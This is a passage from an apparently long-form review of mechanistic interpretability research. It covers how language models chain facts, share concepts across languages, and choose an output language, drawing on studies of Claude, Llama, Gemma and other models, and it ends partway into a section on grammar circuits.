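A three-fact question has two hidden links, one more than a two-fact question. If each link worked 60% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro would get 36% of the three-fact questions right, which is close to the actual figure. The same method gives an estimate of 10% for Opus 4. This rough calculation suggests that each extra link reduces a model's accuracy by a similar proportion. Newer models are not always better, since Opus 4 beat its successor, Opus 4.5.

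Models may also not take the steps in order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examined questions for which both the first intermediate entity and the final answer could be decoded from Llama 3's layers. For a substantial share of these questions, the final answer appeared in an earlier layer than the intermediate entity, and this became more common as the number of hops rose. The paper suggests that models may not follow explicit reasoning circuits.

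Biran and colleagues found a similar pattern. At the last token of the prompt, three of their four Llama models encoded the final answer in a slightly earlier layer, on average, than the intermediate entity. But the intermediate entity had appeared in a much earlier layer at the end of the song's title. An early answer may also come from a shortcut that runs alongside the chain, as in the Dallas example. And the model may not use all the information that researchers can decode from a layer.

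In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what a model uses at each depth. They gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts about time intervals. In one example, a conference runs from 13 January to 13 March, which is "the same time as between May 13 and" a date whose month, July, the model has to predict. If the three given months are $A$, $B$ and $C$, the model has to infer the interval $\gamma = B - A$ and then compute $D = C + \gamma$, continuing from December to January where necessary. The correct month was among the model's top three predictions 85.4% of the time.

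After running all combinations of months, the team split the vector at the last token into parts:

$$\phi = \mu + h_A + h_B + h_C + h_{AB} + h_{BC} + h_{CA} + h_{ABC}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all prompts, and $h_A$ is the part that depends on the first month alone. $h_{AB}$ is the part that depends on the first two months jointly, with their separate effects subtracted, so it can encode the interval between them. Only $h_{ABC}$ can encode the answer itself, because the answer depends on all three months.

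Removing $h_{AB}$ reduced accuracy most in layers 15 to 17, while removing $h_{ABC}$ reduced it sharply after layer 17. Removing $h_{AB}$ at layer 15 also prevented $h_{ABC}$ from forming in later layers. Llama therefore chains steps in the strict sense, computing the interval first and relying on it for the answer. Models from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families showed the same progression.

The parts $h_{BC}$ and $h_{CA}$, for the other two pairs of months, were also neatly organised by the interval between their months, but removing them barely affected accuracy. Someone who had only decoded these intervals could have mistaken them for steps in the calculation.

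### A common format for intermediate results

An intermediate result is more useful if many later components can read it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) argues that models keep some of these results in a common format. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that most of the brain's processes run separately, but some of their results enter a shared workspace that many processes can use. The paper claims that the common format is similar in function to this workspace, and takes no position on whether models have experiences.

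The method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* starts from what a vector makes a model likely to say, now or later in the text. For each layer $\ell$, the team computed

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

This is the average effect, over 1,000 prompts, of a small change in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ on the final layer at the same or a later position. Combined with the model's output weights, it gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The workspace at any moment is the set of strongly active directions, typically about 25.

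On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with the direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

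Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answer directly, which suggests that the model still had to compute the answer from the concept. This makes it less likely that the swap changed the answer without a second step, simply because the "spider" direction already contains a bit of "8".

The method also revealed steps in the expected order. As Opus 4.5 computed (4+17)×2+7, the value 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42, then 49. Activation patching confirmed that these values mattered at the depths where they appeared. But the apparent order can depend on the decoding method. The tuned lens, a related method trained to match the model's final output, tended to skip the intermediate values and show the answer, which makes it harder to draw conclusions about order from decoding alone.

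To test whether different operations read the same representation, the team replaced the model's representation of "France" with that of "China" in prompts about France's capital, language and continent. The model then gave China's capital, language and continent. In a larger test with 16 operations on countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 cases, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Models may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or the method may fail to find the directions that represent them.

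These results are more direct evidence for a shared format than for shared circuits, since separate circuits for capitals and languages could both use the same representation of "France". The model also does only part of its work in this format. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of about 46 characters, it broke its own line at roughly the right place, and changing the count in the workspace didn't affect the break. When the model was asked for the length of a line, the same change moved its answer from 46 to 65. The model apparently has a special-purpose mechanism for line breaks and uses the workspace when it has to report the count.

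Removing the ten strongest workspace directions at each position, across a wide range of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero but barely affected multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification. Chaining seems to depend on the workspace much more than single-step recall does. The limit that Wang, Yue and colleagues found still applies, because a common format lets a later layer read "Texas", but that layer must also have stored the state's capital.

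### Writing the steps down

Written reasoning largely avoids this limit. When a model writes "Dallas is in Texas" before answering, "Texas" becomes part of its input and enters at the first layer. The next lookup can then use facts stored in any layer, including those found only in the lower layers, and each further step gets a full pass through the model. In the workspace experiments, removing workspace directions hurt Sonnet 4.5's performance on school mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly, probably because the text held the intermediate results. The model still has to choose useful steps to write and compute each one in the ordinary way.

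## How Claude 3.5 Haiku answers one question in three languages

The Dallas example shows a model chaining facts in one language. Lindsey and colleagues also kept the question the same and changed the language. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes three short prompts, each of which ends with an open quotation mark so that the next token has to begin the answer:

| Language | Prompt | Top answer |
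|---|---|---|
| English | The opposite of "small" is " | large |
| French | Le contraire de "petit" est " | grand |
| Chinese | "小"的反义词是" | 大 |

The evidence suggests that Claude 3.5 Haiku gives these answers using a single mechanism that finds the opposite of "small", followed by a step that picks the right word in each language. The evidence is much closer to this arrangement than to a separate mechanism for each language, though the original account left out one important step.

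### From word pieces to an answer

In the French prompt, the main steps are:

1. "Contraire" reaches the model as two tokens, "contr" and "aire". Early features join them into a word and activate more abstract features that respond in many languages. At "petit", features for small size become active.
2. In the first few layers, features at the last quotation mark indicate the language. Some respond to quotation marks that open in French text, and others to the beginning of a French document.
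3. In the middle layers, antonym features become active at the same position. They respond just before the opposite of a recent adjective.
4. The antonym features and the features for "small" together lead to features for "large", which also respond in many languages.
5. The features for "large" and for French together activate features that make the model write "grand".

The English and Chinese graphs have the same outline, so Lindsey and colleagues divide the computation into an operation (finding the opposite), an operand ("small") and a language. This division is a simplification, because the fuller French graph also contains a weaker group of features that predicts some word for size, and the English circuit differs from the others in ways that make English the default output.

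### Changing one part at a time

If the operation, the operand and the language are separate, it should be possible to change one and keep the other two. The team tested this by suppressing one group of features and activating another. They took the synonym features from the English prompt 'A synonym of "small" is "', and the features for heat from the English antonym prompt with "hot" in place of "small". They tested both groups on all three prompts.

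| Part changed | English prompt | French prompt | Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation: antonym to synonym | little | minuscule | Chinese for "tiny" |
| Operand: "small" to "hot" | cold | froid | Chinese for "cold" |
| Language | Chinese for "big" | big | grand |

The first two rows are the main evidence for a shared mechanism because they test whether the shared features affect the answer. The same features could be active in all three languages without affecting the French or Chinese answer. The team took features from an English prompt and put them into a French or Chinese one, and the model wrote the word for "cold" in the language of that prompt. If the model had separate machinery for each language, the inserted features should have done nothing, or perhaps made it write an English word such as "cold". The later parts of the model must therefore be able to use the inserted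 features in all three languages, and must get the language from somewhere else.

The language swap shows that the model can keep the operation and the operand while the output language changes. It doesn't show that anything carries over from English, because the team inserted features for the new language itself.

The French results are slightly less certain than they appear in the table, because Lindsey and colleagues measured only the next token, which was "min" for "minuscule" and "f" for "froid".

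The synonym swap also required pushing features far outside their normal range. The team set the antonym features to −5 times their normal activity and the synonym features to 6 times their activity on the synonym prompt. The new answer overtook the old one at about 4 times the natural activity. The operand swap needed much smaller changes, with the old features at −0.5 times and the new ones at 1.5 times their usual activity.

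One likely reason is that the synonym features are only part of what makes the model give a synonym. The prompt still contained the word "opposite", and parts of the model outside the chosen features may still have made "large" more likely. The experiment shows that these features can change the operation, but not that they alone determine it when the model runs normally. However, the crossover was at about the same strength in all three languages, which is easier to explain if the features act on the same mechanism in each.

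Lindsey and colleagues compared the directions that activate synonym features with those that activate antonym features. Every pair pointed at least partly the same way, so synonym features are not simply antonym features in reverse. This overlap makes sense if both groups respond to similar requests, such as one for a word related to "small". Lindsey and colleagues suggest that both groups can be understood as function vectors.

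The swaps also changed other features as expected. After the synonym swap, the features for "large" fell to 20% or less of their normal activity, while features earlier in the circuit stayed the same. But the method forces some features to respond as the graph predicts, so the team considers changes in the model's answer the most important evidence.

### How many features the prompts share

The simplified graphs contain 27 features that the team classed as multilingual. Of these, 20 (74%) were active on all three prompts, but only 10 (37%) appeared in all three graphs after the team removed the less influential parts.

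The difference matters because a feature can be active without contributing much to the answer. But a feature just above the cut-off in one language and just below it in another would count as unshared, even if it contributed almost equally in both. Neither figure, then, probably shows the true amount of sharing. Both also leave out features that the team had already classed as belonging to one language, so neither measures the overlap between whole circuits.

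Three other questions gave similar results: the colour of aubergines, the capital of Peru and the chemical symbol for gold. In each case, the team found a set of features active in English, French and Chinese. These features were 0.8–2.6% of the nodes in each graph, but 10–58% of the paths ran through them. This suggests that they have a disproportionate influence on the answer, although in some graphs most paths didn't pass through them. The gold question is also an easier case, because the answer is "Au" in all three languages, so the model doesn't have to choose a word for each.

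### Comparing translated paragraphs

To find out how common such sharing is, Lindsey and colleagues collected paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each layer, they measured the overlap between the features active anywhere in a paragraph and those active anywhere in its translation. Some features are active on almost any text, so they also measured the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Only overlap above this baseline is evidence that the model represents the same meaning in the same way.

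Features in the first and last layers were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were more often shared. This fits the antonym circuit, which starts with French tokens and ends with a French word but uses multilingual features in between. Even in the middle layers, though, the overlap was well below one half. This may be because a transcoder can split one concept into several narrow features. If it had separate features for smallness in French and in Chinese, the test would count them as different even if the model used them in the same way.

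The team also ran the test on a smaller model with 18 layers. Feature overlap was clearly higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese. These pairs do not share an alphabet, so shared tokens are least able to explain their overlap. The difference between the models was smaller for English and French. According to Anthropic, Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that the smaller model does.

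This is consistent with larger models having more abstract representations, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The models may also differ in their training data, and each had its own transcoder, one of which may divide concepts more finely than the other. The test measures only which features are active, so two languages could share the features for "large" and still use separate components to produce them.

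### Why longer texts overlap more

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (September 2025) reported that the overlap between translations rises with the length of the text. This could be a flaw in the measurement, because a longer text gives features more chances to become active by accident or for reasons unrelated to meaning, such as a word's position. Alternatively, the model may build a fuller representation of a text as it reads, and this representation may become more similar in the two languages.

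To separate these explanations, the team compared single sentences from English paragraphs with the matching sentences from their French translations. First and last sentences have about the same average length, so accidental activity should affect both equally. The overlap was usually higher for the last sentence, when the model had already read the rest of the paragraph.

The team then paired sentences from unrelated paragraphs and found that the last sentences shared fewer active features than the first ones. This counts against the explanation that last sentences just activate more general-purpose features, which would probably have increased the overlap here too. Together, the two results suggest that context makes the active features more specific to the topic, so translations share more of them and unrelated texts share fewer.

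Anthropic asks readers to treat this work like preliminary results at a lab meeting. If the finding is confirmed, overlap scores from texts of different lengths are not directly comparable, and scores from very short prompts like the antonym question may understate how much a model shares between languages once it has more context.

### The missing attention step

The original graphs do not explain how the antonym features combine with the features for "small". The antonym features are active at the end of the prompt, while "petit" comes earlier, so an attention head has to carry information from one position to the other. In the French graph, an arrow runs from the features for "small" to those for "large". But attribution graphs hold fixed where each head attends, and the antonym features seem to act partly by changing where heads attend. Lindsey and colleagues drew the connection as a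 dotted line and described it as a kind of counterexample to their method.

They suspected that the model has "opposite heads", attention heads that turn a meaning into its opposite as they copy it. An earlier forum post, *Antonym Heads Predict Semantic Opposites in Language Models*, had found heads in several other models whose weights map "hot" to "cold" and "north" to "south". This made the idea plausible but didn't explain what would make such a head act on this prompt.

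Four months after the original study, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain attention. A head's score for a position depends on the residual stream at both ends of the link, so they split both streams into features and multiplied out the result:

$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, \big(u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\big) + \text{terms for biases and errors}$$

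Here $x_q$ is the stream at the position that the head writes to, and $x_k$ is the stream at a position it might read from. The features at the first position have activities $a_i$ and directions $u_i$, and those at the second have activities $b_j$ and directions $v_j$. Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. The team also calculated how much each head contributes to each arrow in the graph:

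$$a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^{\top} W_{OV}^{h}\, v_s\big)\, A^{h}_{t,s}$$

where $s$ is the feature at the start of the arrow, $t$ is the feature at its end, and $A^{h}_{t,s}$ is the attention that head $h$ gives from the position of $t$ to the position of $s$. To keep the number of possible routes manageable, the team used features from the residual stream at every layer, so that each arrow crosses only one layer of heads.

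On the French prompt, a limited group of attention heads was responsible for the change from "small" to "large". Features for "opposite" at the end of the prompt and features for adjectives at the earlier position both affected these heads' attention. When the team suppressed only the "opposite" features' influence on attention, the model became much less likely to write "grand" and began to predict "petit" and words with a similar meaning, such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing the adjective features had a similar but weaker effect.

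This fills much of the gap for the French prompt. The features for "opposite" help determine where the heads attend, and the heads turn "small" into "large". The operation enters through the query and the operand through the value, while the adjective features act through the key. Kamath and colleagues think the model mixes at least two mechanisms here, so this is only part of the explanation.

A head divides its attention among all positions, so a high score for "petit" matters only relative to the scores elsewhere, and researchers using this method still have to look for important competing influences by hand. More importantly for the multilingual question, the published antonym example is only in French, so it doesn't show whether the same heads carry out this step in English and Chinese.

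### What kind of composition this is

There is strong evidence, at least in French, that features for the operation change what attention heads attend to, which changes the model's output. Swapping the operand adds evidence that the model reuses its antonym mechanism within each language, since the mechanism that turned "small" into "large" also turned "hot" into "cold".

There is good evidence that the model reuses features across languages, but less evidence that it reuses the rest of the circuit. The English synonym and heat features worked in French and Chinese prompts, so the model uses a common format for the operation and the operand. A different group of attention heads could still read that format in each language, which would fit the view that circuits share representations but have separate readers. Comparing the heads on all three prompts, and then disabling the same ones in each,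 would test this directly.

The example also appears to involve two steps, in which the model first represents the idea of largeness and then produces a word for it. Todd and colleagues had left open whether a model can chain two transformations, such as finding an opposite and expressing it in another language. The language swap comes close to this, because it made the model answer an English prompt in Chinese. But the published swaps changed only the inputs to "large" or the language of the answer. None replaced the intermediate "large" with another concept, as the team did when it replaced Texas with California, so the evidence for chaining is less direct than in the Texas example.

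Some details may depend on the wording of the prompts. The features that indicate the language respond partly to open quotation marks, which most sentences don't have. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues found similar features in much smaller models on a prompt asking for the opposite of "men", but not consistently in other contexts (*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, 2025). Models probably also track the language in other ways.

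A later joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describes attribution graphs as "execution traces", which record how a model handled one prompt rather than the general algorithm it follows. Three graphs for "small" can't show how Haiku finds opposites in general, or whether it uses the same mechanism for rare words, less common languages or longer sentences. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on Haiku because its weights are not public, but they can now look for the mechanism in open models. The joint review includes a graph of the French prompt in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced a public tool that traces attention as well as MLP features in the open model Qwen3-1.7B.

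## The shared representations in the middle layers and the role of English

Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to use many of the same features for "large" whether a prompt is in English, French or Chinese. These features could represent largeness independently of any particular language, or they could represent the English word "large", with the model translating French and Chinese prompts into English before it works on them. Which is true also matters outside interpretability, because a model that works through English might carry English grammar, metaphors or cultural assumptions into its other languages.

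The two views are harder to separate than they sound. A vector inside the model can lie closer to the English word "large" than to the French word "grand" without being an English word. Much of the dispute is about what this closeness means.

### English words inside Llama 2

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied the Llama 2 models. Their training text was 89.7% English and only 0.13% Chinese, though that still amounted to 2.6 billion tokens of Chinese.

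The team used the logit lens, a way to read off which token a middle layer would predict if the model stopped there. It takes the model's final step, which compares a vector with an output vector for every token, and applies it to an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$P^{\ell}(t) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U h^{\ell}\big)_t$$

where $h^{\ell}$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and each row of $U$ is the output vector of one token $t$.

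In one task, the prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then the French word "fleur", which the model had to translate as "花". In other tasks, the model had to repeat a word or fill a gap in a sentence. The team chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have a single-token English translation, so it could compare the probabilities of pairs such as "花" and "flower" at every layer.

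In the first 40 of the largest model's 80 layers, the lens gave almost the same probability to every token, so neither word had a noticeable probability. From layer 41 to layer 70, the English word was more likely than the Chinese one. The Chinese word became more likely only in the last ten layers. The smaller models showed the same pattern, both when translating and when filling gaps.

Wendler and colleagues were cautious about interpreting this as translation through English. They suggest that the middle layers work with concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. They measured how closely the model's vectors lined up with the output vectors of tokens in general, on a scale where 100% is typical of a token's own vector. The figure was about 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%, so most of what the middle layers represent lies in directions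 that have little effect on the lens.

### Why the logit lens may favour English

The lens always produces a prediction over tokens, even for a vector that contains nothing about language. An invented example with two directions, one for the meaning "flower" and one for Chinese, shows what can happen:

| | Meaning direction | Chinese direction |
|---|---|---|
| Output vector of "flower" | 3 | 0 |
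| Output vector of "花" | 2 | 4 |
| Middle layer | 2 | 0 |
| Late layer | 2 | 1 |

A token's score is the sum of the products in each column. At the middle layer, "flower" scores 3 × 2 = 6 and "花" scores 2 × 2 = 4, so the lens gives the English word about seven times the probability of the Chinese one. At the late layer, "flower" still scores 6, but "花" now scores higher, at 4 + 4 = 8. The lens therefore shows English first and Chinese later, although the model never represented English. This pattern requires only that the English output vector depend more on meaning, which Wendler and colleagues consider a likely result of training mostly on English.

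The vocabulary may add to this effect. All the Chinese words in the study were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. If a word consists of several tokens, the lens can show only the first, while the English translation may be a single token. On the repetition task, the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English word, whereas in the other languages the English word's probability rose first. The team thinks this difference may be due to the Chinese words being single tokens.

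The tuned lens would create the opposite problem. It is trained to match the model's final output, so it would tend to show the Chinese word even if the model had used English in its intermediate layers. Patching avoids both problems because it doesn't need a lens.

### A concept averaged over five languages

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) began by patching between two translation prompts in the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 32 layers. In the first prompt, the model had to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and in the second, the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the residual stream at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

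With patching before layer 12, the model still wrote the Chinese word for "lemon". Between layers 12 and 16, it wrote "limone", the Italian for "lemon". In later layers, it wrote "libro", the Italian for "book". The last position therefore receives the output language before the concept, so patching can change the language without changing the concept. This order may be specific to translation, since Dumas and colleagues report that Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order when models recalled facts.

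These results leave two explanations open. The model could represent concepts separately from languages and use one mechanism for producing words in each output language. Or it could represent a concept only as a word of a particular language and use a separate translation mechanism for each pair of source and target languages. With five languages, the first explanation requires 5 mechanisms and the second requires 20.

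To decide between them, the team took the model's representation of "book" from prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian and averaged the five. They inserted this average at the French word for "lemon" in the French-to-Chinese prompt. The model wrote the Chinese word for "book", and gave it a higher probability than when the team inserted a representation from a single language. If each representation were tied to its language, averaging across languages should have disrupted the output.

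Averaging over different prompts with the same pair of languages did not help, so the gain seems to come from combining languages. Dumas and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. One plausible reason for the gain is that a German word with two meanings often has a Russian translation with only one of them. Five other models showed the same gain, including Aya 23 8B, a model trained specifically to be multilingual.

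This is strong evidence that models share representations of simple concepts across languages, but much weaker evidence that those representations are neutral between languages. If the model had converted all five words into something close to the English "book", their average would also be close to "book" and should work just as well. The experiment also used common nouns for things that are easy to picture, so it provides little evidence about words such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit" (the feeling of being alone in the woods), which has no simple equivalent in other languages.

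### Models whose main language is not English

Comparing models with different training data is a better way to separate the effect of shared representations from the role of English. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and Llama 3 with Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, and BLOOM, whose training data was relatively balanced between languages. The title refers to a theory that one region of the human brain combines what we know about a thing from sight, sound and language.

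The team measured the similarity between the models' representations of 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations, then subtracted the similarity between sentences that did not match. In all the models, translated pairs had more similar representations than mismatched pairs, most clearly in the middle layers.

The logit lens gave different results for each kind of model. From layer 17 until layer 31, close to the end of the model, Llama 3's vectors for Chinese Wikipedia text were closer to the English translation of the next token than to the Chinese token itself. Baichuan-2's middle layers were closer to Chinese, even for English text. BLOOM's middle layers had no clear main language, and the closest tokens were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning.

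BLOOM is the most informative case because its representations of translations are similar to each other but not close to any one language. Models can therefore share representations across languages without a pivot language, at least for English and Chinese. When a model does have a pivot, Baichuan-2 shows that it need not be English. The pivot effect seems to come from whichever language dominates the training data.

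Wu and colleagues also tested whether the shared representations affect what models write. They subtracted Llama 3's representation of "Bad" from that of "Good" and added the difference to a middle layer while the model continued Spanish and Chinese texts. This English vector changed the sentiment of the text about as effectively as a vector made from Spanish or Chinese words.

The same approach worked outside ordinary language. Given "4=1+", a model would normally write "3". The team added a vector representing the difference between the English words "two" and "three", and the model instead wrote "2+1", which keeps the equation true. At the best vector strength, the model made this kind of correction in more than 90% of cases. The English vector probably did more than make the symbol "2" more likely, because the model also adjusted what came next.

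### Content words and grammatical words

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) make the strongest case for an English bias. They had four large models write sentences, rather than single words, in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and used the logit lens to check whether each word's English equivalent appeared in an earlier layer. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote a French sentence about a boat, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in earlier layers, but English equivalents of "du" and "le" did not.

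The results for Mandarin were:

| Model | Languages in its training | Mandarin words that passed through English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya 23 35B | 23 | 41% |

Models trained on more languages relied less on English by this measure, but they also differed in size and design. Nouns and verbs often passed through English, while grammatical words such as prepositions and articles seldom did in Llama and Aya. This is evidence against the idea that these models compose a whole English sentence and then translate it. However, the percentages have the same problems as the logit lens. It would help to compare them with figures for a third language, such as how often the Dutch word appears while a model writes German.

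Schut and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards 72 topics. For each topic, they made vectors from sentences in each of the five languages and added them while the model wrote. They counted an attempt as successful if the model's sentence contained the target word and remained coherent. English vectors generally worked best, even compared with vectors made from the language the model was writing in.

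The team argues that vectors from all languages should work equally well if the representations are universal, but this doesn't quite follow. A model trained mostly on English may identify the topic of an English sentence more reliably, so English sentences would give a cleaner vector even for a neutral concept. This could be tested by averaging the vectors from several other languages, as Dumas and colleagues did with concepts, and seeing whether the average matches the English vector. The advantage of English also varies between studies. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, English was only about as good as the text's own language.

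Schut and colleagues suggest that the choice of task may explain part of the disagreement. A translation prompt has one correct next word, while an open-ended sentence can continue in many ways. A model's representation of a concept could be language-neutral even if the process that selects what to write about is biased towards English.

### Changing the amount of English in training

Baichuan-2 and BLOOM differ from Llama in many ways besides their languages. Harrasse and colleagues controlled for this by training their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the data. The other four languages made up the rest in equal parts, so each had only 2.5% when English had 90%.

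The team trained a set of 12-layer models, each with about 178 million parameters, on web text, and a set of 4-layer models, each with about 69 million, on translated children's stories. They also trained a 12-layer model on equal parts of the four languages other than English. All the models used a tokenizer that the team had developed on equal amounts of the five languages.

The team then trained cross-layer transcoders on a balanced sample and measured how evenly each feature was active across the languages. For each feature, they counted the short text sequences in which it was active and calculated the share $p_l$ that came from each language $l$. The multilingual score is the entropy of these shares, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

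$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \ln p_l$$

A feature that is equally active in all five languages scores 1, and one active in a single language scores 0. Suppose 80% of a feature's activity is in English and 5% is in each of the others. English contributes 0.179 to the sum and each other language contributes 0.150, for a total of 0.778. Dividing by $\ln 5$, or 1.609, gives a score of 0.48.

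The score can be misleading for individual features. A feature that is equally active in French and German, and inactive in all other languages, scores only 0.43. The mostly English feature in the example scores higher, even though the French and German feature is a clearer case of sharing. A feature that responds to full stops could score close to 1 without representing any meaning. To summarise a layer, the team averaged the scores, giving more weight to features that were active more often.

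In the 12-layer models, the average score was fairly low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. Harrasse and colleagues call this curve U-shaped, although it is an upside-down U. The curve had the same general shape at every proportion of English in the training data, and in Llama 3.2 1B. In the model trained without English, the score peaked in layers 5 and 6, so a model does not need English to develop shared features.

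Attribution graphs for individual prompts showed a similar pattern. Groups of features in the middle layers responded to several languages, while those in the early and late layers were mostly specific to one. However, some features in the first layer already connected words with the same meaning, and some graphs from the 90% English model had no group of English features in the late layers.

### Is the shared space architectural?

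Harrasse and colleagues conclude that the shared space is a "fundamental architectural property" rather than a result of English dominance. There is good support for the claim that English dominance isn't the cause, but the experiment can't show that the architecture is, because the 12-layer models all had the same architecture. Comparing them can only show that the pattern persists when the data changes.

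The 4-layer models are the main evidence that architecture matters, because their scores were similar in every layer. The team suggests that a model needs a minimum size for the pattern to appear. But these models also had fewer parameters and were trained on much simpler text, so depth may not be the reason. Training a 4-layer and a 12-layer model on the same text would be a fairer comparison.

Training data could also produce the pattern without any dominant language. People write about food, weather and families in all five languages, and a model can save space by storing what it learns about these subjects only once. If this is the cause, a model with the same architecture should share much less between languages when the text in each language covers unrelated subjects.

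The team's own results show that the data has some influence. The overlap between the features of English and those of other languages rose from 77% to 84% as the share of English increased. In these models, the other languages overlapped more with each other (89%) than with English, which is not what we would expect if English were the centre of the shared space. Harrasse and colleagues also write that data composition partly drives the shared space, which is difficult to reconcile with calling it purely architectural.

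The test also covers only five languages, three of which are European and share an alphabet and many words. A feature active equally in English, French and German, but never in Arabic or Chinese, would score 0.68, so a fairly high average doesn't guarantee sharing between distant languages. The models are tiny compared with commercial ones, and the team did not fully test how much the results vary with different random starting values.

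The transcoders leave out some of the computation too. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports that transcoders of this kind explain about 70–80% of the variance in the MLP outputs of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The graphs also hold attention fixed. Language-specific processing could be more common in the parts that these methods miss, but there is no direct evidence of this.

### How the late layers choose a language

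A model that shares representations in its middle layers still has to produce words in one language. Harrasse and colleagues found that the output language depends partly on a small number of features in the last layers. Most features respond to something specific, but each of these was active on 50–100% of the tokens in its language. They were mostly inactive at the beginning of a text, where the first few letters could belong to English, French or German.

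These features get much of their input directly from the prompt's tokens and from features in early layers. Information about the language can therefore reach the end of the model separately from the shared representation of the concept. This fits the patching results from Llama 2, in which the language could change while the concept stayed the same.

To test what the features do, the team used prompts such as "Autumn, winter, summer and spring are the four" in French, English and German. They set the late features for the original language to zero and added those active on a translation of the prompt. The correct word in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking of next tokens. But to make it the top prediction, the team usually had to change other features too, or try several strengths for the changes.

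The late features therefore influence the output language but do not fully control it. This result is weaker than that of the language swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where changing the language features was enough to change the answer. The difference may come from the models, the quality of the transcoders or the choice of features. Neither experiment shows whether every language uses the same output mechanism.

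### English as the default output

Lindsey and colleagues found that English has an advantage at this last stage in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The multilingual features for "large" have stronger direct links to the English word than to its French or Chinese equivalents. To write "grand" or "大", the model relies more on additional features that combine the meaning with the output language.

English prompts also strengthen the English answer indirectly. Some features make "large" less likely and its equivalents in other languages more likely. The features for English quotation marks suppress these features, which leaves the direct link to "large" unopposed. English is thus the default output, and the model needs extra activity to write in another language.

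Other models show signs of the same arrangement. Harrasse and colleagues found that dominant languages had fewer of the features that are active on most tokens, which is what we would expect if the model needs less of a signal to write in its default language. Schut and colleagues mixed the representations of the same question in two languages, for example a question about Canada's capital in English and in Dutch:

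$$h = \alpha\, h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\, h_{\text{English}}$$

The models answered about as accurately as they had in the two original languages, so the mixture preserved the fact. But they answered in English more often than in the other language.

In models trained mostly on English, English may be privileged in two ways that are consistent with all these studies. Middle-layer representations are closer to English content words than to their equivalents in other languages, and English is the easiest language for the model to produce. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that models must translate into English to process other languages, and it is mixed on whether English vectors are better for steering.

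Results from Baichuan-2 suggest that the middle layers are close to the model's dominant language rather than to English in particular. It is less clear whether dominance also explains the default output, because the detailed evidence comes from Haiku. Repeating the Haiku analysis on a model trained mainly on Chinese would help settle this. If dominance is the cause, that model's multilingual features should link most directly to Chinese words, and writing in English should require the additional features.

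## Grammar circuits across languages

Almost every language has a word for "small", so a model could share that meaning across all of them. Grammar tests sharing differently because languages have only some rules in common. English and Spanish verbs change with the number of their subject, as in "the parent is" and "the parents are", but Chinese verbs do not. If models reuse circuits for grammatical operations, researchers can use shared rules to predict which languages should share a circuit.

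Grammar also limits how much of another language a model could process through English. It might interpret the French "petit" by way of "small", but English has no rule for choosing between the masculine "petit" and the feminine "petite".

### One signal for singular and plural

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, studied subject-verb agreement in Google's Gemma 2B. Their English prompts came in pairs that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, such as "executive" and "executives", with a short clause between the noun and the verb. They wrote Spanish pairs in the same style. Activation patching gave almost the same circuit in both languages:

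1. Information about the subject reaches the end of the prompt mainly through attention in layer 13.
2. One attention head in that layer, L13H7, writes a signal there for singular or plural.
3. Neurons in the MLP layers that follow read this signal and raise the matching verb forms.

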